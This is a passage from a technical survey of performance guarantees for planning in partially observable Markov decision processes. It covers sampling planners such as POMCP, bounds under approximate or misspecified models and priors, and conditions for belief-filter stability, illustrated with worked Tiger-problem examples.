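where Q(h, a) is the average total reward that has followed a so far, N counts visits, and c is a constant. The square root is a bonus for actions that the planner has rarely tried. When the simulation reaches a history that is not yet in the tree, the planner adds it and finishes the run with a simple default policy, usually random actions. It then updates the averages along the path. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the best average. After the real observation arrives, the particles whose simulated observation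 matched it become the new belief.

The size of the state space has little effect on POMCP, which explains its popularity. For discrete problems, its averages of simulated returns converge to the optimal values as the number of simulations goes to infinity. However, POMCP offers no bound on how far its choice is from optimal after a finite number of simulations. Sampling of this kind is especially prone to missing rare dangers. If an accident happens in one run in a thousand, there is about a 61% chance that it won't appear in any of 500 independent simulations.

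A related planner, DESPOT, fixes a limited number of random scenarios in advance and searches them using upper and lower bounds. Its guarantee holds with high probability but weakens as the number of possible observations grows. Lim, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs*, explain that both planners fail when observations are continuous, like a distance reading or a camera image. The simulator then never produces the same observation twice, so every branch holds a single particle and the tree cannot represent an agent that is still unsure after an observation.

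### How many particles are enough?

The usual remedy is to weight the particles. After each observation, the planner follows Bayes' rule and multiplies each particle's weight by the likelihood of that observation in the particle's state, so particles that fit the observation better count for more. Lim and colleagues treat a set of C weighted particles as the state of a new, fully observed decision problem and ask how far its optimal values are from those of the original POMDP.

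The proof uses an algorithm that is not meant for practical use. The algorithm's estimates are close to the optimal values of both the original problem and the particle version, so the two sets of optimal values must be close to each other. The probability that this fails is of the order of C^D · e^(−kC), where C is the number of particles, D is the planning depth, and k depends on the problem and the accuracy required. For large C, the exponential factor dominates and the probability falls towards zero. The bound does not depend directly on the number of states or observations, but it does depend on how unequal the particle weights can become. A very sharp sensor makes the bound worse because it leaves most particles with almost no weight.

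The theorem lets a designer take any sampling planner for fully observed problems, run it on particle beliefs, and keep its convergence guarantee, but each simulated step takes about C times as much work. On five benchmark problems, a simple planner built this way was competitive with the leading specialised ones.

The theorem provides only a weak guarantee for a particular run. Lev-Yehudi, Barenboim and Indelman (2023), in *Simplifying Complex Observation Models in Continuous POMDP Planning with Probabilistic Guarantees*, prove a generalised version with explicit constants and test a planner on a 15-step navigation task with a prize of 100. With that task's horizon and rewards, their formula requires more than a billion particles to guarantee an error below 10 at any positive level of confidence, whereas their planner used 250. The theorem therefore cannot confirm that the planner was accurate,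 though it may well have been, since the proof adds up worst cases over every branch of the tree.

### Counting what the search has missed

Barenboim and Indelman obtain bounds that hold in every run. The bounds require discrete states, actions and observations, and bounded rewards. They also require access to the model's probabilities, whereas POMCP needs only a simulator. With those probabilities, the planner can add up the total probability of the futures it has explored.

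The plan "listen twice, open the door if the sounds agree, otherwise walk away" makes a convenient example. Suppose the planner has simulated only the runs in which both sounds are correct. They have a total probability of 0.7225 and pay 8 each, so they contribute 5.78 to the plan's value. The other runs have a total probability of 0.2775, and each pays at least −102 and at most 8. The plan's value therefore lies between −22.5 and 8.0. Once the planner has also simulated the runs in which the sounds disagree, only 0.0225 of the probability is missing and the interval shrinks to between 2.98 and 5.45. (The true value is 2.98, because the missing runs are exactly the ones that end with the tiger.)

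The width of the interval is the missing probability times the range of payoffs still possible. The bounds are valid however the planner chose its runs, and a rare accident that it never sampled is still counted in the missing probability at its worst possible payoff. The same calculation, maximised over actions, bounds the optimal value. If the upper bound for one action falls below the lower bound for another, the planner can permanently discard the worse action. If only one action is left, it is optimal and planning can stop.

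Barenboim and Indelman added these bounds to POMCP in two ways. DB-POMCP searches as POMCP does and uses the bounds only to choose the final action. RB-POMCP also uses them to guide the search. The table gives the average total reward over 15 steps on four test problems, in which an agent tries to avoid the tiger, samples rocks, finds its way to a goal, or decides when to feed a baby.

| Problem | Number of states | POMCP | DB-POMCP | RB-POMCP |
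|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | −5.59 | −1.05 | 1.53 |
| Rock Sample | 1,801 | 5.69 | 7.86 | 8.50 |
| Navigate to Goal | 25 | 68.45 | 62.37 | 61.21 |
| Baby | 2 | −12.49 | −12.13 | −11.97 |

The Tiger row shows that a guarantee that holds only in the limit doesn't ensure good results when planning time is limited. POMCP lost more than five points on average in this problem, which has two hidden states, although a positive average was possible. The Navigate to Goal row shows the opposite result, which Barenboim and Indelman attribute to the caution of a search that weighs best and worst cases instead of averages.

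The main limitation is problem size. In a five-step test on Laser Tag, which has 5,930 states and about 1.5 million observations, the bounds brought no improvement (−3.97 against −3.92 for plain POMCP). The implementation assumes the best or worst possible reward for everything it has not explored, so in a large problem the intervals are wide and overlap. Choosing the action with the highest lower bound is then only a heuristic. Tighter estimates for the unexplored part should help, but Barenboim and Indelman leave them to future work.

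### Planning with a cheaper sensor model

For a robot with a camera, the observation model may be a large neural network, and a planner has to consult it thousands of times for each decision. Lev-Yehudi and colleagues study what happens if the robot keeps the accurate model p for updating its real belief but plans with a cheaper model q. They measure the discrepancy at a state s by

Δ(s) = ∫ |p(o | s) − q(o | s)| do,

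which is twice the total variation distance. Swapping the models at one future step can change the expected reward from then on by at most Δ(s) times the largest total reward still available. Adding up the steps bounds the difference in value for any fixed plan:

|V_p − V_q| ≤ Σᵢ Vᵢᵐᵃˣ · E[Δ(sᵢ)].

Here Vᵢᵐᵃˣ is the largest total reward available from step i on, and the expectation uses only the simplified model. The robot can therefore estimate Δ at a large sample of states before it sets out, and never needs to run the accurate model while planning.

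In the test, a simulated robot has to find the gate of a walled arena without hitting the walls. It locates itself well near six beacons (the "light") and poorly elsewhere (the "dark"). In the light, the accurate sensor model is a mixture of 1,126 Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, and the simplified model is a single Gaussian. The two models are identical in the dark. Over 100 runs with each model, the simplified one greatly shortened planning, even including the time to compute the bound.

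Where the models differed, Δ averaged 0.083, so their probabilities for any event differed by at most about 4 percentage points. Even so, each early step in the light adds about 9 to the bound, and five such steps add about 45, nearly half the prize. Lev-Yehudi and colleagues found that the actions with the best *guaranteed* value tended to lead away from the light. A robot that followed them would avoid the places where it sees best, because those are the only places where the simplified model is inaccurate. The convergence proof assumes that the planner never resamples its particles (replacing those of low weight with copies of the others), but the experiment needed resampling to keep the filter stable.

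*Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) extends the approach to agents that give more weight to bad outcomes than to average ones. It measures risk by the *conditional value at risk*, the average cost in the worst fraction α of runs. Pariente and Indelman bound this value using a simplified model, discard actions that the bounds rule out, and report that this substantially reduces computation.

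### The model behind the certificates

All these methods assume that some model is correct. HSVI computes both of its bounds from the model's transition and observation probabilities, and Barenboim and Indelman multiply the same probabilities to calculate how likely the futures left out of the search are. Lev-Yehudi and colleagues allow for a wrong sensor model, but only because they also have the right one and can measure the difference. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Massas and Indelman, 2026) describes Barenboim and Indelman's guarantees as holding "in the nominal setting", meaning for the model as given. Its own bounds cover a set of transition models, but only for agents that can see the state. If the Tiger agent's hearing is right 65% of the time but 85% in its model, HSVI's bounds still converge to 5.16, while the plan they certify loses about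 12 points per round.

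## How much is lost when the model is nearly right?

The Tiger agent that believes its hearing is 85% accurate waits for a lead of three and expects to earn 5.16 per round. If its hearing is really 75% accurate, the same plan earns 0.50. No plan earns more than 0.85 at that accuracy, so the agent's mistake accounts for at most 0.35 of the 4.66 drop.

The *regret* here is 0.35, the true value of the best plan minus the true value of the plan the agent followed. The *prediction error of value* is 4.66, the value the agent's model predicts for its plan minus the value the plan really has. The table gives both for several true accuracies. The agent always assumes 85% and waits for a lead of three. (The last two columns come from unrounded values.)

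| True accuracy | True value of the agent's plan | Best plan | True value of the best plan | Regret | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | −12.15 | Walk away | 0 | 12.15 | 17.31 |
| 75% | 0.50 | Lead of four | 0.85 | 0.35 | 4.66 |
| 80% | 3.46 | Lead of three | 3.46 | 0 | 1.70 |
| 85% | 5.16 | Lead of three | 5.16 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 6.65 | Lead of two | 7.49 | 0.83 | −1.49 |

At 80%, the agent earns a third less than it expected but has no regret, because its plan is still the best one. At 95%, it earns more than it expected, but its regret is larger than at 75% because it keeps listening after it should have opened a door. Earning more than expected therefore doesn't show that the plan is good.

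An agent that plays many rounds can estimate its prediction error by comparing its average reward with the 5.16 its model predicts. At 75% accuracy, the reward varies by about 20 from round to round, so a shortfall of 4.66 would be noticeable after about a hundred rounds. The agent can't estimate its regret from its rewards alone, because regret also depends on what other plans would have earned.

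The two quantities are still related. Let M be the true model and M̂ the agent's. Let π* be the best plan under M and π̂ the best plan under M̂. Then the regret is

[V(π*; M) − V(π*; M̂)] + [V(π*; M̂) − V(π̂; M̂)] + [V(π̂; M̂) − V(π̂; M)].

The middle bracket cannot be positive, since π̂ is the best plan under M̂. The last bracket is the prediction error. If the value of every plan differs by at most δ between the two models, the prediction error is at most δ and the regret is at most 2δ. If the planner only comes within ζ of the optimum under its own model, as HSVI does, the regret is at most 2δ + ζ.

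At 75% accuracy the three brackets are −3.34, −0.97 and 4.66. The agent's model overvalues a lead of four by 3.34 and a lead of three by 4.66, and these errors largely cancel when the agent compares the two plans. At 65% the brackets are 0, −5.16 and 17.31. The best plan is now to walk away, which is worth 0 at any accuracy, so no matching error cancels the overvaluation of listening. A wrong sensor model does the most damage when the agent must choose between a plan that relies on the sensor and one that doesn't.

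### Changing the model one step at a time

To bound the regret, we need a value for δ. Lev-Yehudi and colleagues bounded the error from a cheaper sensor model by swapping the models one future step at a time, and the same argument covers errors in the dynamics and the starting belief. Suppose the agent acts H times under an arbitrary plan, and the reward at each step varies over a range of width B. For every state and action, let the true and assumed joint distributions of the next state and observation be at most ε apart in total variation. If the transition probabilities are within ε_T and the observation probabilities within ε_O, then ε is at most ε_T + ε_O. Let the true and assumed starting beliefs be ε₀ apart.

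Correcting the agent's starting belief can affect all H rewards, so it changes the plan's value by at most ε₀HB. Correcting the probabilities that govern what follows action t leaves everything up to that action unchanged and can affect only the H − t rewards still to come, so it changes the value by at most ε(H − t)B. The numbers H − 1, H − 2, …, 1 sum to H(H − 1)/2, which gives

|V(π; M) − V(π; M̂)| ≤ ε₀HB + εB·H(H − 1)/2.

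Reinforcement learning researchers call such results simulation lemmas. The bound already covers an agent that updates its belief with the wrong model, because the agent's choices still depend only on past actions and observations.

For a horizon of 100, rewards between 0 and 1 and a correct starting belief, an error of 0.001 per step gives a prediction error of at most 4.95 and a regret of at most 9.9. An error of 0.01 raises these bounds to 49.5 and 99. Total reward always lies between 0 and 100, so a regret bound of 99 rules out almost nothing. Keeping the guaranteed regret below 1 requires an error of about 0.0001 per step. To estimate a sensor's accuracy with a standard error of 0.0001, an engineer would need about 13 million test readings if the sensor is right about 85% of the time.

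Regret can actually grow with the square of the horizon, as the bound allows. Consider a machine that earns 1 per step at full speed and 0.99 at reduced speed. At full speed it breaks for good with probability 0.01 after each step, but the agent's model leaves out breakdowns, so the agent runs it at full speed. Over 100 steps, the model predicts earnings of 100, but the agent earns 63.4 on average. Reduced speed would have earned 99, so the regret is 35.6. Over 10 steps the regret is only 0.34, so making the horizon ten times as long multiplies the regret by about a hundred.

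The loss grows this fast because a breakdown is permanent, a case the bound has to allow for. If someone repaired the machine after one lost step, full speed would earn about 99 over 100 steps, as much as reduced speed, and the agent would lose almost nothing from its mistake.

The bound on prediction error can be far too pessimistic. In the Tiger round at 75% accuracy, each listen has an error of 0.10 and the later rewards vary over a range of about 110, so each listen can contribute up to 11 to the prediction error. The agent listens 5.57 times on average, which gives a bound of 61. The actual prediction error is 4.66, because one misleading sound seldom decides the outcome.

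With discounting, the same argument bounds the regret by 2γεB/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.95 this is 760εB. Total reward varies by at most 20B, so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches about 0.026. In the repeated Tiger problem, with an error of 0.10 and a reward range of 110, the bound is 8,360, although total rewards differ by at most 2,200.

People who learn models from data often measure the error differently. Zheng, Wu and Lin (2018), in *POMDP Model Learning for Human Robot Collaboration*, learn a driver's hidden states from motion-capture data, aiming for an assistance system planned on the learned model to perform close to optimally. They call one model an α-approximation of another if every transition probability is within α of its counterpart. These errors can add up, so with 100 states, α = 0.001 still permits a total variation distance of 0.05 at each step. Their definition also requires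 the two models to have identical observation probabilities, so it doesn't cover errors in the sensor model.

### A wrong prior

An error in the starting belief adds much less to the regret than an error of the same size at every step, because it enters the bound only once. It adds at most 2ε₀HB. The hidden state can include which of several models is true, so the same bound holds for an agent with a wrong prior over models. With a horizon of 100 and rewards between 0 and 1, a prior that is wrong by 0.01 adds at most 2 points of regret.

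This holds only for an agent that plans exactly. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that use their beliefs more crudely. Its main example is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current belief and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. The paper deals mostly with bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options, or "arms", with unknown average payoffs.

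"Bayesian Decision-Making under Misspecified Priors with Applications to Meta-Learning" proves that Thompson sampling with a prior that is wrong by ε has an expected reward at most 2H²εB lower than with the right prior, where H is the number of steps and B bounds the reward per step. When two agents with these priors see the same history, their beliefs differ by at most 2ε, averaged over the histories that the right prior produces. Their choices therefore differ with probability at most 2ε at any step, and at most 2Hε over the whole run. A difference in choices can lower the reward for a run by at most HB. For an algorithm that draws n hypotheses before each choice, the bound is n times as large.

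This bound is much worse than the one for an exact planner because Thompson sampling is not optimal even under its own prior, so the middle bracket in the regret formula may be positive. A contrived example in the paper shows that the dependence on the square of the horizon is unavoidable. Among a great many arms, one gives a reward of nearly 1 and the others give almost nothing. An extra arm gives a reward of 1 with a small probability ε, and otherwise gives a tiny reward that reveals which arm is the good one. An agent with the right prior occasionally tries the extra arm because it might be the best, and so learns which arm is good, while an agent whose prior sets ε to zero never tries it and keeps guessing.

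With ε = 0.001 and a horizon of 100, the upper bound is 20 and the loss in this example is about 5. An exact planner with the same wrong prior would pull the special arm immediately to gain information, and its regret would be at most 0.2.

Some Bayesian algorithms have no bound of this kind. Simchowitz and colleagues mention a rule that always chooses one particular arm if the prior gives any probability to that arm being the best. An arbitrarily small change to the prior can then change every choice the agent makes.

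An appendix extends the result to a prior over whole POMDPs, with hidden states, observations and transitions. The bound is still 2nH²εB, provided that the expected reward at each step stays within a range of width B. But n can be very large for algorithms that look ahead. For a simple two-step planner in the bandit setting, with 6 arms, 10 samples per arm and 10 further samples for each of these, the formula gives n = 1,380. The bound therefore gets weaker as the planner samples more, although a planner that looked ahead perfectly would have the far smaller bound of 2εHB.

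One of their simulations shows that the kind of error matters as well as its size. In each episode, the agent makes ten choices among six arms, which form two groups with strongly correlated payoffs within each group. Thompson sampling that learned the average payoffs from earlier episodes but assumed the arms were independent levelled off well below Thompson sampling with the correct prior. When it also learned the correlations, from 5,000 exploratory episodes, it performed nearly as well as with the correct prior.

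### Right beliefs with the wrong plan

The step-by-step bound counts every difference between the two models, whether or not it affects what the agent believes. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, 2025) instead compares the belief MDPs of the two models. In that paper the agent minimises costs, so a loss is an excess cost. The paper's total variation distance is twice the usual one, but the figures below use the usual scale from 0 to 1.

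At a given belief, each action leads to a probability distribution over next beliefs. Suppose a Tiger agent starts at even odds and listens. If it hears correctly 85% of the time, its belief moves to 0.85 or 0.15, each with probability one half. If it hears correctly 75% of the time, its belief moves to 0.75 or 0.25, again with equal probability. Turning one distribution into the other means moving all of the probability by 0.10, which is their *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. This definition requires a distance between states, which here is 1 between the tiger's two positions.

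The distance between two belief MDPs, written Δ, is the largest such distance over all beliefs and actions. Demirci and colleagues prove that

Δ ≤ 3D(d_T + d_O),

where D is the largest distance between two states, and d_T and d_O are the largest total variation distances between the transition and observation probabilities of the two models. For the Tiger agent this gives 0.30, against 0.10 at even odds.

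They then distinguish two ways of using a plan made for the wrong model. In *policy transfer*, the agent updates its belief with the true model and takes the action that the plan prescribes for that belief. An example is the robot that updates its belief with its accurate camera model but plans with one that takes less computation. Under full *misspecification*, the agent uses the wrong model both to plan and to update its belief.

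In the Tiger round, the plan for 85% hearing can be stated as a rule about beliefs: open a door once the agent is about 98.3% sure. If the agent's hearing is 75% accurate and it knows this when it updates, a lead of three sounds on one side makes it only 96.4% sure, and a lead of four makes it 98.8% sure. It therefore waits for a lead of four, which is the best plan for 75% hearing, and the regret of 0.35 disappears even though the rule came from a plan for 85% hearing.

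At 65% accuracy, correct beliefs make the result worse. The agent now needs a lead of seven to become 98.3% sure, which takes about 23 listens, and it scores −14.15 per round. With the wrong filter it scores −12.15, because its misplaced confidence makes it stop sooner. Even when the agent's beliefs about the tiger are correct, its plan still assumes that further listening will soon reveal where the tiger is.

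### The model term and the belief term

Demirci and colleagues split the loss into a part due to the wrong plan and a part due to wrong beliefs. Let zₜ be the correct belief at step t and πₜ the belief on which the agent acts. The loss from each action is how much worse it is than the best action, assuming that the agent behaves optimally from then on. The total loss is exactly the discounted sum of these losses.

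Some of each charge would arise even if πₜ were correct, because the plan was made for another model. The rest arises because πₜ differs from zₜ. Bounding each part gives

loss ≤ 2γLΔ/(1 − γ)² + 2L Σₜ γᵗ E[W(zₜ, πₜ)].

Here W is the Wasserstein distance between beliefs, and L is the maximum rate at which the optimal cost changes with the belief. In policy transfer with the correct starting belief, the belief term is zero. The model term has the same multiplier as the step-by-step bound, which is 760 at a discount of 0.95.

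Under full misspecification, every update with the wrong model adds a new error to the belief. Let e be the largest average error that a single update can add, and let K₂ be a constant that limits how far one correct update can spread two beliefs apart. Then

E[W(zₜ₊₁, πₜ₊₁)] ≤ K₂ E[W(zₜ, πₜ)] + e.

If K₂ is below 1, the effects of old errors and of a wrong starting belief fade, and the average discrepancy settles at no more than e/(1 − K₂).

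Suppose K₂ is 0.5 in both models and the discount is 0.95. The model term is then at most 760L times the bound on Δ, and the wrong filter adds another 76L. The filter may still matter, because the factor of 760 is mostly slack. If the optimal costs of both models change at a rate of at most L, a sharper version of the theorem reduces the model term from 760L to 38L. The wrong filter still adds 76L, which is then two-thirds of the bound.

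The sharper bound's advantage over adding up errors step by step grows with the horizon, because the sharper bound grows with 1/(1 − γ) and the step-by-step bound with its square. Suppose states are at most 1 apart and costs vary by 1 per step. At a discount of 0.95, the sharper bound is informative for combined errors d_T + d_O of up to about 0.031, and the step-by-step bound for errors of up to 0.026. At 0.99, the limits are 0.028 and 0.005. For agents that minimise their long-run average cost, Demirci and colleagues also obtain a bound on the loss *per step* that does not depend on how long the agent runs, provided K₂ is below 1 in both models.

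This improvement depends on demanding conditions. The state space must be compact, costs must not jump between neighbouring states, and γK₂ must be below 1. In one version of the theorem, K₂ = τ(1 + 2σ), where τ is the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions from two different states under the same action, and σ is the largest such distance between the observation distributions of two states. The condition on γK₂ therefore holds when the next state depends little on the current one, and a sensor that distinguishes states better makes it harder to meet.

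The tiger stays where it is while the agent listens, so τ = 1. With 75% hearing σ is 0.5 and K₂ is 2, so the theorem for a wrong filter does not apply at a discount of 0.95. It would apply only to an agent whose hearing was less than about 51.3% accurate. (The theorem for policy transfer with the right starting belief needs only a finite L, which every problem with finitely many states and bounded costs has.)

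In one of their examples, the state is a position between 0 and 1, and random noise disturbs every move. They can guarantee a K₂ below 1 for any sensor when the noise's standard deviation exceeds 1.2, which is more than the length of the interval. Many useful problems don't meet these conditions, and for those we are left with the cruder step-by-step bound.

### When a small sensor error is not small

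Total variation is a strict measure, because two sensor models can predict almost the same readings and still be far apart in it. However, a counterexample from Demirci and colleagues shows that a less strict distance is not enough for the sensor model.

In the tiger problem, suppose that every growl has a pitch between 0 and 1, and that the pitch is uniformly distributed whichever door the tiger is behind, so listening is useless. The agent's model divides the range into 1,000 equal strips and assumes that a tiger on the left growls only in the even strips and a tiger on the right only in the odd ones. Shifting each pitch by at most a thousandth turns the true distribution into the assumed one, so the Wasserstein distance between them is at most 0.001, yet the agent believes that a single growl reveals exactly where the tiger is.

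The planner listens once, opens a door and expects a total reward of 9. Since it meets the tiger half the time, its average reward is −46, whereas walking away would have given it 0. Narrowing the strips brings the Wasserstein distance as close to zero as we like, but the loss doesn't shrink and the total variation distance stays at 0.5.

Errors in the dynamics sometimes weaken the guarantee less. If the distribution of observations changes only gradually from one state to the next, Demirci and colleagues can measure the transition error by the Wasserstein distance. This matters when a grid replaces a continuous state space. For dynamics with continuous noise, the total variation distance between the grid model and the real dynamics is 1 however fine the grid, while the Wasserstein distance shrinks with the size of the cells. If the observation distribution changes gradually and the dynamics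 are smooth enough, the bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to the cell size.

This result fails for a sensor with a sharp threshold. Suppose a robot stops at position 0 or position ½ with equal probability, and a lamp lights up if the robot is at ½ or beyond. The robot can tell exactly where it is from the lamp. But if its model puts the second stopping place slightly below ½, the robot expects the lamp never to light up and so expects to learn nothing from it. Half the time the lamp does light up, which has probability zero under the model, so Bayes' rule is undefined.

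If a sensor has Gaussian noise with standard deviation s and an unnoticed bias c, the total variation distance between the modelled and true distributions of its readings is at most about 0.4c/s. For a rangefinder with 10 centimetres of noise and a 1-centimetre bias, the error is about 0.04 at every step. That is four times the error at which the regret bound for 100 steps became nearly vacuous, although a particular plan may lose almost nothing from such a bias.

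## Does the belief recover from a wrong starting point?

If someone carries a robot to another floor overnight, it may start the day with accurate maps and sensors but a wrong belief about where it is. It updates that belief by Bayes' rule, using the right transition and observation probabilities. *Filter stability* means that, as observations accumulate, the robot's belief approaches the one it would have had from a correct starting belief. The regret bound of 2ε₀HB for a wrong starting belief covers the case where the initial error matters at all H steps, but with a stable filter the error's influence on the belief fades.

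A belief can recover because the world changes until its starting state no longer matters, or because observations reveal the state.

### Forgetting and finding out

Suppose the tiger changes doors with probability 0.1 at every step while the agent hears nothing. If the agent believes the tiger is behind the left door with probability b, its next probability is 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.1 + 0.8b. A second agent with belief c moves to 0.1 + 0.8c, so the gap between them shrinks by a factor of 0.8 at each step. After 10 steps 11% of the gap remains, and after 20 steps about 1%. The agents converge because both lose whatever they knew about the tiger's location, and both end up giving each door a probability of about one half.

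Now suppose the tiger stays put and the agents listen with 85% accuracy. Each sound from the left multiplies both agents' odds that the tiger is on the left by 5.67, so the ratio between their odds never changes. But as both odds grow, both probabilities approach 1, so the gap between them shrinks toward 0.

The table shows the gap between an agent's belief and the correct one when every sound comes from the left. The agent's belief starts at 0.01, when it should start at 0.5.

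| Step | Tiger moves, no sounds | Tiger stays, sounds from the left | Tiger moves, sounds from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| 1 | 0.392 | 0.796 | 0.443 |
| 2 | 0.314 | 0.725 | 0.145 |
| 3 | 0.251 | 0.347 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 0.201 | 0.087 | 0.005 |

When the tiger does not move, the first sound widens the gap between the beliefs. A sound from the right would have reduced it to 0.148, and the average gap over both possible sounds is 0.472, slightly below where it started.

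The last column falls fastest because the two effects reinforce each other. A sound adds the same amount to the logarithm of each agent's odds, so the difference between the two logarithms stays the same. The tiger's possible move then shrinks that difference by at least 20%, whatever the agents have heard, and by about two-thirds when both beliefs are near 0.95. Clear observations push the beliefs toward certainty, where the possible move shrinks the difference fastest.

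With two states, this difference in log-odds is the Hilbert metric. Kara and Yüksel use this metric to show that beliefs converge for every sequence of observations, not just on average. Their result requires every observation to be possible in every state. It also requires the next-state distributions from different states to be comparable, so a next state that is possible from one state must be possible from all of them.

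### Starting beliefs that rule out the truth

Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, so no observation can raise a probability of zero. If the tiger stays put and the agent starts certain that the tiger is on the right, a thousand sounds from the left will not change that belief. Most stability theorems therefore include a *support condition*, which requires the agent to give positive probability to every state in which the world might start.

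The agent can recover even if it starts with a very small probability on the truth. If it gives the left door a one-in-a-million chance, it reaches even odds once it has heard the tiger on the left eight more times than on the right, which takes about eleven listens if the tiger is there. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the initial odds against the truth. If the tiger can move, the agent can recover even from a probability of zero, because one prediction step raises it to 0.1.

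A starting belief can also look almost right and still exclude the truth. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect Priors in Partially Observed Stochastic Control*, give an example in which a hidden number is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A channel transmits the number correctly half the time and otherwise transmits 0. The agent has to guess the number, and its loss is the squared error. Suppose it believes that the possible numbers are 1/n and 1, where n is large. When it receives a 0, it takes this for a failed transmission and guesses about ½, although the best guess is ⅓. As n grows, its average loss tends to 3/16, while the right starting belief would give 1/6. (Kara and Yüksel present 3/16 as the limit of the best loss when the number really is 1/n or 1. That limit is 1/8, but their conclusion stands.)

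More transmissions would not help this agent. If the number is 0, the agent receives an endless run of zeros, which are equally likely under both of its hypotheses, so its belief stays at even odds while the correct belief approaches certainty. Kara and Yüksel prove that the optimal cost does vary continuously with the starting belief if the change in that belief is measured in total variation, but in this example that change is ½ for every n.

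A starting belief that rules out the true state can also make the update undefined. In the row of four cells with the goal in cell 3, suppose the agent is certain that it starts in cell 1 but is really in cell 2. It moves east and probably reaches the goal. From cell 1 it could only have reached cell 2 or stayed in place, so its model gives seeing the goal a probability of zero. Bayes' rule then gives no new belief. A programmer can make the agent stop, keep its old belief or start again from a uniform one, but the optimality proof doesn't justify any of these choices.

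The agent in the corridor at least finds out that something is wrong. The agent that is certain of a stationary tiger's location gets no such warning, because its model gives each sound from the left a probability of 0.15, so it can always update. Ten such sounds in a row have a probability of about six in a billion under that model, but the filter does not check how unlikely the whole sequence is.

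### How quickly the dynamics erase an error

*Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 1998) presents a method for tracking systems with too many parts for a computer to store the exact belief. The method replaces the belief with a simpler one after each update. Each replacement adds a new error, so Boyen and Koller needed to know whether old errors fade.

They measure the error by *relative entropy*, Σₛ b(s) log(b(s)/c(s)), where b is the correct belief and c is the approximate one. Euclidean distance is unsuitable because a single observation can increase it by any factor. An observation can also increase relative entropy, but never on average.

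Boyen and Koller measure forgetting by the *mixing rate*. For each pair of starting states, they add up the probability that the two next-state distributions have in common, and the mixing rate is the smallest of these sums. The moving tiger goes to each door with probability at least 0.1 wherever it starts, so each door adds 0.1 to the overlap and the mixing rate is 0.2. Boyen and Koller prove that each transition multiplies the relative entropy by at most one minus the mixing rate, which for the tiger is again 0.8.

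This guarantee can become very weak in large systems. For ten independent tigers, each changing doors with probability 0.1, the mixing rate is about 0.0018, although a wrong belief about any one of them fades as quickly as it would with a single tiger. Boyen and Koller obtain much better rates for systems of weakly interacting parts by tracking a separate belief for each part. For a robot that moves one cell at a time along a corridor, the mixing rate is zero, because the robot cannot reach the same cell in one move from two distant starting cells.

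*Duality Theory for Filter Stability in Hidden Markov Models* (Mehta, 2026) describes an example by Kaijser in which a wrong initial belief never recovers, even though the starting state's influence on the process fades. Four states, numbered 1 to 4, form a ring. At each step the process stays where it is or moves to the next state, with equal probability, and a perfect sensor shows whether the current state's number is odd or even. Without the sensor, the starting state would soon stop mattering to the belief. But the sensor reveals every move, so an agent that starts with the wrong probabilities for states 1 and 3 keeps the same error as the process moves around the ring. If the correct probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 and the agent's are 0.9 and 0.1, the gap stays at 0.4 forever.

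A less reliable sensor would fix this problem. Even occasional wrong readings would make the agent gradually lose count of the moves, and therefore lose its mistaken belief about the start.

### Informative sensors and short memories

McDonald and Yüksel proved a stability theorem that takes the sensor into account. As Kara and Yüksel restate it, each step multiplies the average total variation distance between the correct belief and the one with the wrong starting point by at most (1 − δ_T)(2 − δ_O). Here δ_T is the smallest overlap between two states' next-state distributions under any action, and δ_O is the smallest overlap between two states' observation distributions. If the product is below 1, the belief recovers exponentially fast under every policy.

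When the tiger moves and the agent hears correctly 60% of the time, the product is 0.96, so the theorem guarantees recovery. At 85% the product is 1.36 and the theorem no longer applies, although the agent in the last column of the table still recovered within a few steps. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, object that such a bound gets worse as observations become more informative. They also think that requiring the dynamics to mix well under every policy is usually unreasonable.

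Their own condition concerns only the sensor, so the dynamics can be anything, including a tiger that never moves. A POMDP is *observable* with parameter g if any two beliefs a distance d apart give observation distributions at least gd apart. With hearing that is 85% accurate, two beliefs that differ by d give probabilities of a sound from the left that differ by 0.7d, so g is 0.7. Designers can often raise g by installing more or better sensors, but they may be unable to change the dynamics.

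Under this condition, an agent that starts from a uniform belief approaches the correct belief exponentially fast on average, whatever policy it follows. Even-Dar and colleagues, who introduced the condition, proved only a polynomial rate. On average, an observation lowers the relative entropy between the correct belief and the agent's belief by the relative entropy between the predictions of that observation under the two beliefs. Observability guarantees a minimum reduction, but this minimum depends on the square of the total variation distance, which can be small while the relative entropy is still large. Golowich and colleagues show that whenever the average reduction is too small, the relative entropy must vary a lot from one observation to another, so its square root falls on average by a constant factor as long as the relative entropy is not large.

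An agent in an observable POMDP can therefore discard everything except its last few actions and observations, assume that its belief before them was uniform, and still choose nearly as well as an agent with a complete record. The number of steps it must remember grows only with the logarithms of the horizon, the number of states and the accuracy required. With three actions, two observations and a horizon of 100, there are about 10⁷⁷ complete histories but only 60 million ten-step histories. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) uses the same result to learn a policy when the model is unknown.

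The theorem does not show that ten steps are enough. With the constants in the simpler of the two proofs, a two-state problem with 85% accurate hearing needs about 780,000 observations before the guaranteed average distance falls below 0.02. In the table's run with a stationary tiger, a fifth sound from the left would bring the distance below 0.02. The proof shows how the required memory grows, but a designer has to find its actual length by experiment.

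Observability at every step is also demanding. It requires at least as many possible observations as states, so a robot in a building full of identical corridors doesn't meet the condition, even if the robot could work out where it is after a short walk.

### Exact conditions without actions

For a hidden Markov model, which is a POMDP without actions, the conditions are nearly exact. Mehta assumes finitely many states and observations, and that the right and wrong starting beliefs give positive probability to the same states. The belief then recovers in any of these cases:

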